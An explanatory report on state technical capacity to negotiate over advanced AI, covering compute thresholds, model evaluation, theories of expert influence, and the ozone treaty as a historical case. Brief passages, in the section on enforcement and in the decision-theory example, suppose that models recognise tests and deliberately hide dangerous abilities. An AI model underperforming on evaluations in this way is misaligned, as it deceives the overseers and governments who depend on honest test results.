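# Building state technical capacity to negotiate over advanced AI

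## What must a government know to negotiate over advanced AI?

Technical capacity is a government's ability to understand and check technical claims, using people and tools it can rely on. In negotiations over advanced AI, those claims concern what a system can do, how much harm it could cause, and whether anyone could catch a state or company breaking the rules. A few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build the most advanced systems and know the most about them. Governments have begun to negotiate over these systems, but most ministries cannot test one themselves.

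A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a lab is a company that develops such models. The word "frontier" causes trouble for lawyers because the models it covers change over time. In the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, it covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) presents this definition alongside others based on the computing used in training, and alongside the view that the word is hype, and concludes that the term still lacks an agreed meaning. This matters little in a summit speech, but the parties to a treaty need to know which models they are making promises about.

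To train a model, a lab runs huge quantities of text and other data through a program and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's answers improve. Compute means the specialised chips and computing time used to train and run a model. Some labs publish the weights of a finished model. Anyone with enough compute can then run and test this open-weight model, and can also remove its safeguards. Other labs keep the weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. An outsider needs the lab's permission to examine one of these closed models before the public can use it, an arrangement called pre-release access.

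An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. A government could evaluate every model it can access and still not know whether a rival is training another in secret.

### Technical questions at five stages

Most negotiations pass through five stages, though few do so in strict order. Governments set an agenda, frame the options, draft a text, agree on verification and carry out the agreement. A delegation that cannot answer the technical questions that arise has to trust someone else's answers.

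When governments set the agenda, they need to know whether a reported danger is real. For example, they may need to establish whether a model can help a novice attack a power grid or only repeated what was in its training data. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), from a panel that the General Assembly established in 2025, describes why this is difficult. Companies largely design the safety tests of their own products, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Models sometimes memorise the answers to public tests. They also score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, so those tests no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. A government that cannot interpret such results will struggle to put a danger on the agenda, or to argue that one does not belong there.

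Negotiators must decide whether an agreement should regulate the training of large models, the abilities that evaluations reveal, or the way people use the finished product. Existing rules mostly cover training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared European, American and British approaches and found that all of them relied on training compute and none imposed a duty on what happens afterwards. Yet a developer can get considerably more out of a finished model by letting it attempt a problem many times, reason for longer or use other software. Ansari would keep training compute as a first filter but judges it insufficient on its own. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, likewise warned that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. A delegation that agrees to "regulate large training runs" is therefore taking a side in a technical dispute, and may not realise it.

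Drafting turns the choice into a number, and here the question is whether a compute threshold covers the models it is meant to cover. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties, once training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> of them. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model. A common rule of thumb is

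training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes out at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, just under the European line. Two trillion more tokens would put it over.

The other method starts from the hardware: the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time they run. In March 2025 the largest known AI supercomputer was Colossus, owned by the American lab xAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts its theoretical speed at 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. If its chips ran at 40% of that, a training run on Colossus would have passed the European threshold in about 35 hours. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens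 of models were about to cross the threshold, which was based on the technology of 2023. The threshold can take in models that are no longer exceptional, and it can miss abilities that developers add after training.

Firms also have a financial stake in the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise it to ease the burden on their own firms, while experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a procedure for rebutting the presumption of risk. An official who is told that the threshold is out of date must judge how much of the case is engineering and how much is industrial policy, which is harder because both can apply at once.

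Proposals for international agreements differ far more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which contain thresholds. The ceilings above which training would be illegal range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousandfold difference. One proposal would ban training above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the level at which European law only adds duties, and two others would start licensing or monitoring there. A negotiator therefore needs to know whether a threshold bans training or triggers lesser requirements, as well as where it is set.

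Verification depends on whether an inspector could find an undeclared training run, and the draft may already have made that easy or impossible. The lowest monitoring threshold in the same comparison applies to clusters of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which fit in two ordinary servers. Finding a cluster that small is a very different job from finding Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and drew as much power as a large town. Two of the proposals also cap a cluster's processing speed, at 10<sup>19</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. On paper, Colossus already exceeded both caps in March 2025, so a government that signed either text would have needed to know what to do about machines that existed before the ban.

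Once an agreement or law is in force, somebody has to decide whether a particular model complies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills, the examiner needs to know whether it lacks the skill or recognised the test and held back, a possibility the United Nations panel takes seriously. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff for such questions (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

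### What a government may lack

A government needs people who understand the claims, as well as the tools and access to test them. It also needs officials who can turn the results into treaty text. It may have one of these without the others. For example, a country's excellent university researchers may not have permission to examine a closed model, and a ministry may have a contract for early access but employ nobody who can tell a sound evaluation from a poor one.

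A government's tools and access depend heavily on how a lab releases its model. A government needs chips and skill, but no permission, to examine a model with open weights, while the lab decides how deeply outsiders can examine a closed one. The United Nations panel gives the example of detectors that read a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, which outsiders can apply to a closed model only if the lab gives them access to that activity. Testing has also grown more expensive. Researchers are replacing question-and-answer tests with simulated environments in which a model must carry out a task, and few organisations have paid to build them.

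The officials who write the text get less attention. The panel divides AI capacity into infrastructure, talent, and governance and public service, with no separate category for the skill of translating between technical findings and legal text. If testers find that a model completes half the steps of a simulated cyberattack, drafters must decide whether "half" belongs in an article of the treaty or in an annex, who may revise it, and what happens when the testers change the simulation. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a framework instrument with annexes, alongside a common framework for evaluating frontier models. That would presumably leave much of the technical detail to the annexes, and governments would still need people able to negotiate it.

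Expertise also differs in who controls it. In-house expertise means technical staff the government employs, for example in an AI institute, a public body that tests advanced models or studies their risks. Borrowed expertise comes from companies, universities or other states, through advice, contracts or staff on loan. The lender may have a stake in the outcome. Shared expertise belongs to several governments, as with an international scientific panel or a common testing centre. It avoids dependence on a single lender, but the governments have to agree on what to ask and may wait a long time for the answer.

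Experts sometimes act together across borders, whoever pays them. Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of recognised experts with a claim to knowledge that matters for policy in their field. According to Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the essay that opened a much-cited journal issue on the subject, its members share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act;
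- beliefs about what causes the problem and how policy could change it;
- standards for deciding which claims in their field are valid;
- a policy aim, towards which they direct their professional skill.

These conditions are hard to meet. The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so it lacks the fourth by design. The third is shaky across the field of AI because, according to the panel, evaluation methods are poorly developed. Haas treated control over knowledge as a form of power, and the term is useful here mainly for asking who holds that power when officials are unsure of the facts.

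### Where expertise and compute sit

The United Nations (2026) released the panel's report on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. It adds that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid change in the technology and adapt their rules to it.

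That is the considered view of forty specialists from every region, and it deserves weight, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. The United Nations panel cites a 2024 journal article for the shortage of staff in advanced economies and gives no count of experts by country. It also repeats the widely cited figure that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. That figure comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body, which examined seven initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them and only seven countries belonged to all. Counting memberships does not measure expertise, since a country may have good computer scientists without joining any of the seven, or may join and send delegates who could not explain an evaluation.

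The figures on machines are firmer, but they also need some care. About 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. The panel took these shares from Pilz and colleagues, whose data end in March 2025 and cover an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. They believed the overall distribution to be broadly representative, but pointed out that customers abroad can rent time on a machine, so its location does not determine who uses it. More recent figures from the research group Epoch AI show that ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

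For a negotiator, the split between companies and states may matter more than the split between countries. Companies held about 80% of the computing power in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, up from 40% in 2019, and according to the United Nations panel, private firms produced 91% of notable new models in 2025. Even the US government does not own most of the computing power it negotiates over. For a middle power, meaning a state with real diplomatic or technical weight that is neither the United States nor China, most of the relevant firms are also under another country's jurisdiction. However, testing a model takes far less compute than training one, so a country without large data centres could still learn to test models competently if it had the staff and access to the models.

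### Borrowing or deferring

One answer to the shortage is for governments to borrow what they lack. The United Nations panel leans this way, suggesting technical secondments for regulators, regional AI safety institutes, and coalitions of countries that pool data, capital, compute and talent. On this view, a state without its own specialists can negotiate if it has trustworthy advisers and enough judgement to use them, much as a minister with no medical training can run a health service.

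The rival answer is that governments that lack expertise defer to others, adopting technical claims or draft text they cannot check. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set standards in practice that other countries follow, while Western governments shape the laws that others copy. Borrowing expertise may make this worse. A critique in Tech Policy Press objects that a proposed UN fund for AI would deepen dependence if the dominant firms supplied its compute and technical expertise.

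Copying alone does not prove deference, since a government may have studied a foreign rule and liked it, or its exporters may need it. Okolo and Raji describe a mixed case. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy shares some language with the EU's AI Act, but it sorts risks differently and lists environmental damage and threats to African values separately. Negotiations in which the parties disagreed would provide stronger evidence. If borrowing works, some states with few experts of their own should have succeeded in getting a technical provision into a text, or keeping one out, against the wishes of a party that knew more. If deference is the rule, the numbers and definitions in the final text should match those the labs or powerful states proposed.

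## How does expertise change what a negotiator can get?

Technical advice can change what a government wants from a negotiation and what the other parties will accept. Political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about how much each effect matters, and whether experts have any influence of their own or only lend authority to what powerful states have already decided. The classic studies deal with whaling, banking rules, food aid and the ozone layer. They are useful for thinking about AI because officials in those talks also had to settle questions they could not judge for themselves.

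### How experts change what a state wants

Haas built his theory of epistemic communities on cases where a state does not know its own interests, although most theories of international relations assume that it does. After a shock, such as an accident or an alarming scientific result, leaders may be unable to tell which policy would serve the country, or even which would keep them in office. Their usual procedures no longer fit the problem, so they look for advice.

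Ministers need experts to interpret the problem for them. A minister cannot tell from test scores alone whether to worry, so an expert has to explain what the scores imply, what would happen if the government did nothing, and who would gain or lose from each remedy. In doing so, experts also narrow the minister's choice to the policies they think could work.

Some experts then take posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats, where they write briefings and join delegations. Haas thinks expert knowledge affects policy only when the people who hold it gain some bureaucratic power. By now the state may want something it did not want before. It presses other governments to take the same view, and the resulting cooperation can outlast the balance of power that first made it possible.

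Better knowledge does not always produce a treaty. In talks on international commodity agreements, experts came to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed.

To test the theory, Haas proposed identifying the community's members and their beliefs, then comparing countries where they were active with countries where they were not, and each government's policy before and after they arrived. If countries without such experts adopted the same position at the same time, or if a ministry changed its position before the experts arrived, that would be evidence against the theory. A researcher could also check how the experts respond to new evidence. If it undermines their beliefs about causes, members of an epistemic community should withdraw from the debate, whereas an interest group would keep recommending the same policy.

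Dunlop's *Epistemic Communities* (2011) found 638 publications that cited Haas's essay, but they rarely checked whether a group held the four shared beliefs in his definition of an epistemic community. More often they used the term for any experts who advise on policy. Some of the cases Dunlop reviews also show experts increasing disagreement between governments. In disputes over growth hormones for livestock and a biotech drug that raises milk yields, rival groups in the European Union and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently, and each side used its own group to justify its policy.

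Haas partly answers this objection. He expects politics to decide where the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps, so these cases limit his theory more than they refute it. Experts also may not need to agree on everything. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, described the American arms control community as several factions with common rivals. But the theory becomes harder to disprove as it requires less agreement. Specialists still dispute what an AI evaluation shows, so a government could easily find a respectable expert to support whichever position it prefers.

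### Changing the range of possible deals

Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, objected that the epistemic communities approach contained practically no theory of bargaining. He had spent three years on the American delegation to the United Nations Law of the Sea talks, and he preferred to start with what each party would do if negotiations failed. A party will accept only a deal it prefers to that alternative, and the deals every party would accept make up the zone of possible agreement. Negotiators act on the zone as they perceive it, and experts can change what they perceive.

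Suppose two states are discussing inspections of each other's data centres. One will allow at most five visits a year and the other insists on at least eight, so they cannot agree. Engineers then convince the second state that sealed meters on the chips would make four visits as informative as eight. Its minimum falls to four, and the two can now agree on four or five. If another engineer shows that a state could fake the meter readings, they can no longer agree.

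Sebenius complained that scholars tended to treat cooperation as something states either achieve or fail to achieve, and so neglected who gains most from a deal and whether both sides could have done better. In structured exercises, experienced negotiators from business and government reached agreements that varied widely within the range both sides could accept. A delegation can therefore have sound technical advice and still come away with a poor agreement.

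Sebenius saw an epistemic community as a natural coalition of believers. To get its policy adopted, it has to grow into a winning coalition, with enough supporters to make the policy effective. Opponents need only a blocking coalition strong enough to prevent that. Most of the world's specialists might support a limit on AI training, and it might still fail because one of the two states with the main labs refused to join.

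Knowing more may even weaken a negotiator. Sebenius quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that money, military strength and skill in debate can be disadvantages in bargaining. The same is probably true of expertise. A delegation whose own tests show that it badly needs an agreement may concede more to get one, especially if the other side has seen the results.

Haas's best reply is that a theory of bargaining needs some account of where preferences come from. Sebenius concedes that negotiation analysis, like game theory, does not explain how preferences form. The two accounts are fairly easy to combine. Haas can explain why a government now wants a clause about a danger it ignored last year, and Sebenius can explain what it may have to give up to get that clause.

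### Who chooses the experts and frames their findings

Scholars who explain outcomes mainly by power think both accounts overstate experts' influence. Governments appoint advisers, pay for research and decide which reports to act on. If they choose experts who suit them, the advice will follow the interests of the powerful, and an observer may mistake it for a cause of the outcome.

The history of climate advice gives this objection some support. Hughes (2024), in *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, describes how a 1985 scientific conference in Villach, Austria, called for political action and led to a seven-member advisory group. The US Department of Energy opposed such action and objected that no government officials had taken part in the conference. After arguments between departments, the United States proposed a government-led assessment. The Intergovernmental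 Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) followed in 1988 and overshadowed the scientists' group. Its member governments elect its chair. Hughes quotes Haas's own later verdict that the IPCC's design served "to keep science on a tight leash".

Yet governments probably would not have tried to control the scientists if the scientists had no influence. Haas accepted from the start that power limits what experts can achieve, and that leaders often consult them to justify a policy they have already chosen. But he added that experts hired for this purpose sometimes steer the policy towards goals their employers did not intend. He also pointed to specialists who kept to their professional judgement under outside pressure, such as C. Everett Koop, the American surgeon general, who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. Adler and Haas (1992), in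 *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, suggested that cooperation may depend on states using their power to support practices that experts helped to create.

I would expect the objection to hold best where a government can easily replace an adviser whose findings it dislikes.

Karen Litfin, a political scientist who studied the ozone negotiations, shifted attention from the people who produce knowledge to those who pass it on. As Hughes explains, Litfin found that many scientists were reluctant to say what governments should do, but anyone could use their findings once they were published. Litfin used the term "knowledge brokers" for the people between researchers and policymakers who interpreted the findings and fitted them to a political argument. The framing that prevailed then limited which policies governments could seriously consider.

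Brokers who interpret evidence for negotiators have the most room to shape its meaning when the evidence is uncertain. Grundmann's *The role of expertise in governance processes* recounts a dispute over computer models of ozone loss that could be wrong by a factor of two. The atmospheric scientist Ralph Cicerone told a congressional hearing that the problem could therefore be half or twice as big as predicted. Industry saw this uncertainty as a reason to wait, while its critics saw a need for precaution. A government building technical capacity therefore needs more than good testers. If a lab or an allied government writes the summary that its delegates read, the delegates may never learn that the results support another interpretation.

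In Haas's defence, the people who produce knowledge are sometimes the ones who frame it. Grundmann gives a large role to Sherwood Rowland, a chemist who helped propose the theory of ozone loss and then campaigned for controls. Hughes also finds that Litfin does not explain systematically how power is distributed among the people competing to define a problem, which makes it hard to predict whose framing will win. Haas does explain this, arguing that recognised experts have an advantage because outsiders cannot easily meet their standards of proof. A broker also has less freedom to stretch a finding when somebody on the other side can check it.

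### What an independent test is worth

Decision theory can put a value on being able to check by comparing the best choice a government could make without a test to the best choice it could make after one. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A government must choose between a weak and a strict treaty clause covering a new AI model. It puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 30%. The weak clause costs the country 100 if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is safe. The strict clause prevents the harm but always costs 20, perhaps in lost business. Without a test, the expected costs are:

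weak clause: 0.3 × 100 = 30

strict clause: 20

The government should choose the strict clause, at a cost of 20. If it had a perfect test, it could reserve the strict clause for dangerous models and use the weak one for safe models:

0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0 = 6

The perfect test is therefore worth 14, the difference between 20 and 6. Real tests make mistakes. Suppose that one catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 models, the results would on average be:

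| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Safe | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

The government now chooses the strict clause for a flagged model and the weak clause for a cleared one. It pays 20 in the 31% of cases where the test raises a flag, and 100 in the 6% where the test misses a dangerous model:

0.31 × 20 + 0.06 × 100 = 12.2

This imperfect test is worth 7.8, a little over half as much as the perfect one. When the test clears a model, the weak clause makes sense, because the strict clause is worth choosing only when the chance of danger is above 20%, and only 6 of the 69 cleared models, about 9%, are dangerous.

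Now suppose the government has no test, only a report from a developer who would call the model safe whether or not it was. The report contains no information, so the chance of danger is still 30%, the strict clause is still the better choice and the cost is still 20. The report is therefore worth nothing, and if the government defers to the developer anyway, it will choose the weak clause and face an expected cost of 30, which is 10 more than if it had never seen the report.

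An honestly run test can also be useless if it is too weak to change the decision. If dangerous models learned to hide their abilities and the test caught only 45% of them, about 21% of the cleared models would be dangerous. That is just above the 20% threshold, so the government should choose the strict clause whatever the result. The original test would also be useless to a government that initially put the chance of danger at 60%, because even a clear result would only lower it to 25%.

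The 30% figure is the hardest to defend. Haas cites the philosopher Jon Elster's view that decision-makers can generally list what might happen but cannot attach probabilities to it. Here, without a test, they need only judge whether the danger is above or below one in five. Even that may be difficult for a ministry with no technical staff.

The example also assumes that the government gets whichever clause it asks for. Suppose instead that the developer's home state will sign only the weak clause, and that no agreement would be as bad as that clause. The expected cost is then 30 with or without the test, so knowing the right clause gains the government nothing in the talks. If the government has an even chance of getting the strict clause whenever it asks, the expected cost is 25 without the imperfect test and 21.1 with it. The test is worth 3.9, half its earlier value. A test can also add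 some leverage if the other side trusts the result, since the result may change what that side is willing to sign.

### What small delegations achieve

Small states offer some evidence of what expertise can achieve without much power. In *Manoeuvring at the Margins*, Jones and Deere Birkbeck point out that a state with a small market has little to offer in trade talks in return for concessions, and that stronger countries may threaten it. Small states also tend to have few negotiators and tight budgets, but more staff would not solve the first two problems.

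*Manoeuvring at the Margins* drew on the views of more than 80 trade negotiators from 30 small states, along with case studies and earlier research. Jones (2011) concluded from it that small developing countries can decisively influence the outcome of trade negotiations. The evidence rests heavily on negotiators' perceptions, so it is better at identifying obstacles than at measuring how much each one matters. The countries also differed greatly. The study put annual output per person at $180 in Guinea-Bissau and $9,440 in Barbados. Donors had spent years on training and advice, assuming that weak institutions explained poor results. The study described the success of these efforts as debatable and found that the most useful remedies varied substantially between countries.

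Nauru has one ambassador and a secretary at the United Nations, while the United States has about 200 staff. Arias, whose research is described in an article from Lehigh University, argues that experience can partly make up for such gaps, because over time diplomats build networks, learn the subject and master the rules of the General Assembly. Several of the diplomats Arias interviewed did not know the procedure for getting a proposal onto the agenda. Such knowledge costs little compared with an AI laboratory, but the Assembly is a favourable place to use it. Every state there has one vote and most resolutions are not binding, so a large state has less reason to fight over the text than it would in a treaty that restricted its companies.

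Diana Panke studied all the small member states of the European Union, using quantitative and qualitative methods. One reviewer of her book listed active negotiation and expertise among the ways small members could exert influence. These states also had votes under fixed rules, which a small country at an informal AI summit does not have.

The International Peace Institute's *Small States and the Multilateral System* (2024) recommends that small states become recognised experts on particular issues and use that expertise as leverage. It also suggests that they volunteer to chair negotiations, since other governments may find them less threatening. A chair who knows the subject well can have considerable influence over a draft, even if their state has little to trade.

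Bilateral investment treaties allow a more direct measurement. Many governments begin these talks with a model text, so researchers could compare those texts with the finished treaties to see how much of each side's wording survived. States got closer to their preferred text when their bureaucracies were more capable than their partners'. Bureaucratic capacity covers much more than technical knowledge, and these treaties have only two parties, so the result may not carry over to a large conference on AI. If it does, a country could add technical staff and still lose ground to one that added more.

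## Who supplied the knowledge behind the ozone treaty?

The governments that agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 had to settle several scientific questions, which negotiators of investment treaties rarely have to do. The treaty restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and scientists still disagreed about the damage when the talks began. The firms that made the chemicals knew far more than most ministries about what could replace them. Political scientists still argue over whether scientists or chemical companies did more to shape the treaty.

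### Eleven years without controls

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, make foam and clean electronic parts. In June 1974, before anyone had observed a loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone and survives the reaction, so a single atom can break up many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

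American consumers reacted before their government did. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how a large household-goods company dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975 and others followed, after which federal agencies moved to end most aerosol uses. European governments rejected that approach. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, and its American rivals lost an estimated 20% of the global market because of the one-sided ban, which gave them a reason to prefer international rules to domestic ones.

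Going beyond aerosols was harder because officials needed engineers to tell them what could replace a refrigerant or a solvent, and most of those engineers worked for the firms concerned. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, Edward Parson, who has written a history of the ozone regime, points to two American studies from 1979. The Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the limit at 50%. Supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical authority to show that either figure was too low. The European Commission bought its study of the economics, Kendall's *Social and Economic Implications of Controlling the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons* (1978), from the consultancy Metra. A Metra consultant was still on the Commission's team eight years later.

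In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, which made the danger seem smaller, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. When governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, they promised to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs.

Two months after the convention was agreed, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica each spring. Their discovery therefore cannot explain the convention, though it added to the pressure for a stronger agreement. The ozone hole was also difficult to use as evidence, because scientists had not predicted it and disagreed about whether industrial chlorine had caused it.

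### What delegations learned in 1986

By the early 1980s, governments could choose between six reviews of the science, commissioned by the European Community, the British government, two American bodies and two United Nations agencies. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, thought that industry was exploiting the differences between them. He told Grundmann (2002, *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*) that he set out to get the world's specialists to write a single assessment. NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and others published it in 1986, so delegations without atmospheric scientists no longer had to choose between reports they could not judge.

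The assessment did not cover what controls would cost or how they might work. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) took up those questions at two informal workshops in 1986, before governments began to negotiate limits. Richard Benedick, the American diplomat who chaired the second, told participants they were there to exchange views, not to negotiate. Officials could ask basic questions without committing their governments to anything.

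UNEP's *Report of the First Part of the Workshop* (1986), which covers the meeting in Rome that May, shows how little most governments knew about their own CFC use. More than 170 requests for data had brought 18 replies. The best production figures came from the producers, through the American Chemical Manufacturers Association, and covered perhaps 80–85% of world output.

Participants also tried to agree on how fast demand would grow. An American consultant had reviewed eleven papers and proposed testing annual growth rates of 1.2%, 2.5% and 3.8% up to 2050. British experts and the European chemical industry attacked the forecasts, and participants settled for a range of 0% to 5%. Over 65 years, output would stay level at 0% and grow about 24-fold at 5%. The range committed nobody to very much, but it gave the modellers common limits.

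Officials depended on the producers for information about CFC substitutes. A DuPont manager told the workshop that his company had spent heavily on alternatives without success, and that any it found would probably cost three to six times as much as existing CFCs. An employee of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), Britain's main producer, who represented the European industry, put the figure at eight to ten times. A ministry without its own chemists had no way to tell which estimate was more accurate.

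The second workshop met in Leesburg, Virginia, in September. UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) lists 31 numbered papers, 11 from the United States and none from a developing country. But experts from Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria attended, and the papers gave them analysis their own ministries would have struggled to produce.

For example, John Hoffman of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained why a freeze on emissions would not stop CFCs from accumulating. Of 100 kilograms of one common CFC released in 1987, 84 would still be in the atmosphere in 2000 and 56 in 2030. The gas was entering the atmosphere much faster than it was leaving, so emissions would have to fall by 85% just to hold concentrations steady.

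The delegates borrowed much of this analysis from the US government, which had its own position. One EPA paper examined what would happen if the world adopted the European Community's policy, a cap on production capacity. Several experts doubted that the cap did much to reduce emissions, and European output had not yet reached it. But participants could also compare American work with papers from Canada, Norway, the Soviet Union and others. A Swedish paper proposed limiting the amount each country used, regardless of how much it produced, and someone suggested calling this "consumption". By the following February, the American negotiators' position paper included a formula for consumption, and the treaty also used the concept.

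### Did Europe follow its chemical companies?

The Rome attendance list provides some evidence about the charge that European governments took their positions from industry. France's only expert worked for Atochem, the country's leading CFC producer. At Leesburg, Atochem submitted a paper in favour of a world production ceiling, and the French government did not submit one. West Germany sent one person from a producer and one from its federal environment agency.

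Britain had more expertise of its own. It sent officials from its environment and trade ministries, along with an academic economist and a chemist from industry. *An Assessment of the Economic Costs of Alternative Regulatory Strategies* (Ambler, 1986), by a trade ministry economist, argued that an overall limit on production capacity or use would cost less than bans on particular products. This suited producers, since Europe already had a capacity cap, but it was also orthodox economics. Ambler did not estimate the costs, explaining that there had not been time. Britain could therefore reason about policy for itself but had no figures of its own to check the industry's against.

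Britain's own Antarctic researchers had discovered the ozone hole. According to UNEP's record of a planning meeting in September 1985, a senior British official accepted that CFCs needed controls and that only the method was in dispute. Despite its scientists' findings and this admission, Britain resisted deep cuts. In April 1987 it asked the US State Department to restrain American environmentalists who were campaigning in Britain.

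Later events give firmer evidence of ICI's influence. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* describes how the producers split over substitutes. DuPont and Atochem invested both in HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do, and in HFCs, which contain no chlorine. ICI moved more decisively into HFCs and urged the British government to support an early switch. By the early 1990s the European governments, which had once been the reluctant party, wanted to phase out some of the transitional substitutes sooner than the United States did, with the exception of France. Britain's position changed in step with ICI's investments, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

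Germany fits the charge less well. Falkner gives much of the credit for Europe's turn towards a full phase-out to the German producer Hoechst, which in April 1989 announced a 1995 deadline. But the Community had already agreed in early March to end CFC production by 2000, so Hoechst's announcement came too late to explain the turn. In December 1988 Hoechst had accepted an eventual phase-out, but it was responding to a parliamentary commission that wanted a 95% cut, so the politicians seem to have moved first.

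The American delegation in Rome included a DuPont employee too, as an industry representative. When he warned against adopting any particular growth forecast, EPA and Rand specialists in the same delegation were able to answer him. Industry was represented on both the European and American sides, but the Americans had more people who could check its claims. According to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, the United States later sought a 95% cut by the end of the century, while DuPont maintained that the science justified a limit on production but no immediate reduction.

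### DuPont and the order of events

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) argues that atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials helped determine the timing and strictness of ozone controls, mainly by influencing the United States and DuPont. Haas's general theory of expert communities grew partly out of this case. Falkner accepts that the science mattered but treats DuPont's choices as a cause in their own right. The dates help in judging between the two accounts.

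| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole |
| 1986 | The joint scientific assessment appears |
| June 1986 | DuPont scientists begin a review of the evidence |
| September 1986 | DuPont supports international limits on CFCs |
| November 1986 | The US State Department sets out its principles for a treaty |
| September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol |
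| 15 March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports losses over the northern hemisphere |
| 24 March 1988 | DuPont commits itself to a complete phase-out |
| June 1990 | Governments agree in London to end CFC production |

In the 1986 review, two DuPont specialists used models and assumptions similar to those in the international assessment. They found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. The EPA was already calling for an 85% cut, and one of the two specialists expected strict domestic rules unless industry acted. Both the scientific work and the regulatory threat came before DuPont changed its policy, as they must have if Haas's account is right.

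DuPont also had commercial reasons. Maxwell and Briscoe explain that the two main CFCs were no longer very profitable, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that much while they could still buy the old chemicals, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs. With its research experience, it could expect to do well in the new market. European producers had access to the same science but would accept only limits that left room for growth, so the evidence alone cannot explain what DuPont did.

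At Montreal, governments agreed to freeze CFC consumption at 1986 levels, then cut it from that level by 20% by mid-1994 and by a total of 50% by mid-1999. Experts had persuaded governments that consumption needed to fall, but the 50% figure was a compromise and did not come from any scientific finding. The EPA thought a cut of 85% was necessary to stabilise the atmosphere.

Governments also may not have followed the experts' own reading of the evidence very closely. At Leesburg, Watson had advised delegates to disregard the ozone hole for a year or two while scientists investigated it. But at the signing, Rowland said that "the hole changed everything", because it made governments believe there was a problem. Grundmann suspects that public alarm did more than scientific consensus to bring about controls. In the weeks before the agreement, the *New York Times* alone ran eight articles on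 the subject, compared with two in the whole German press.

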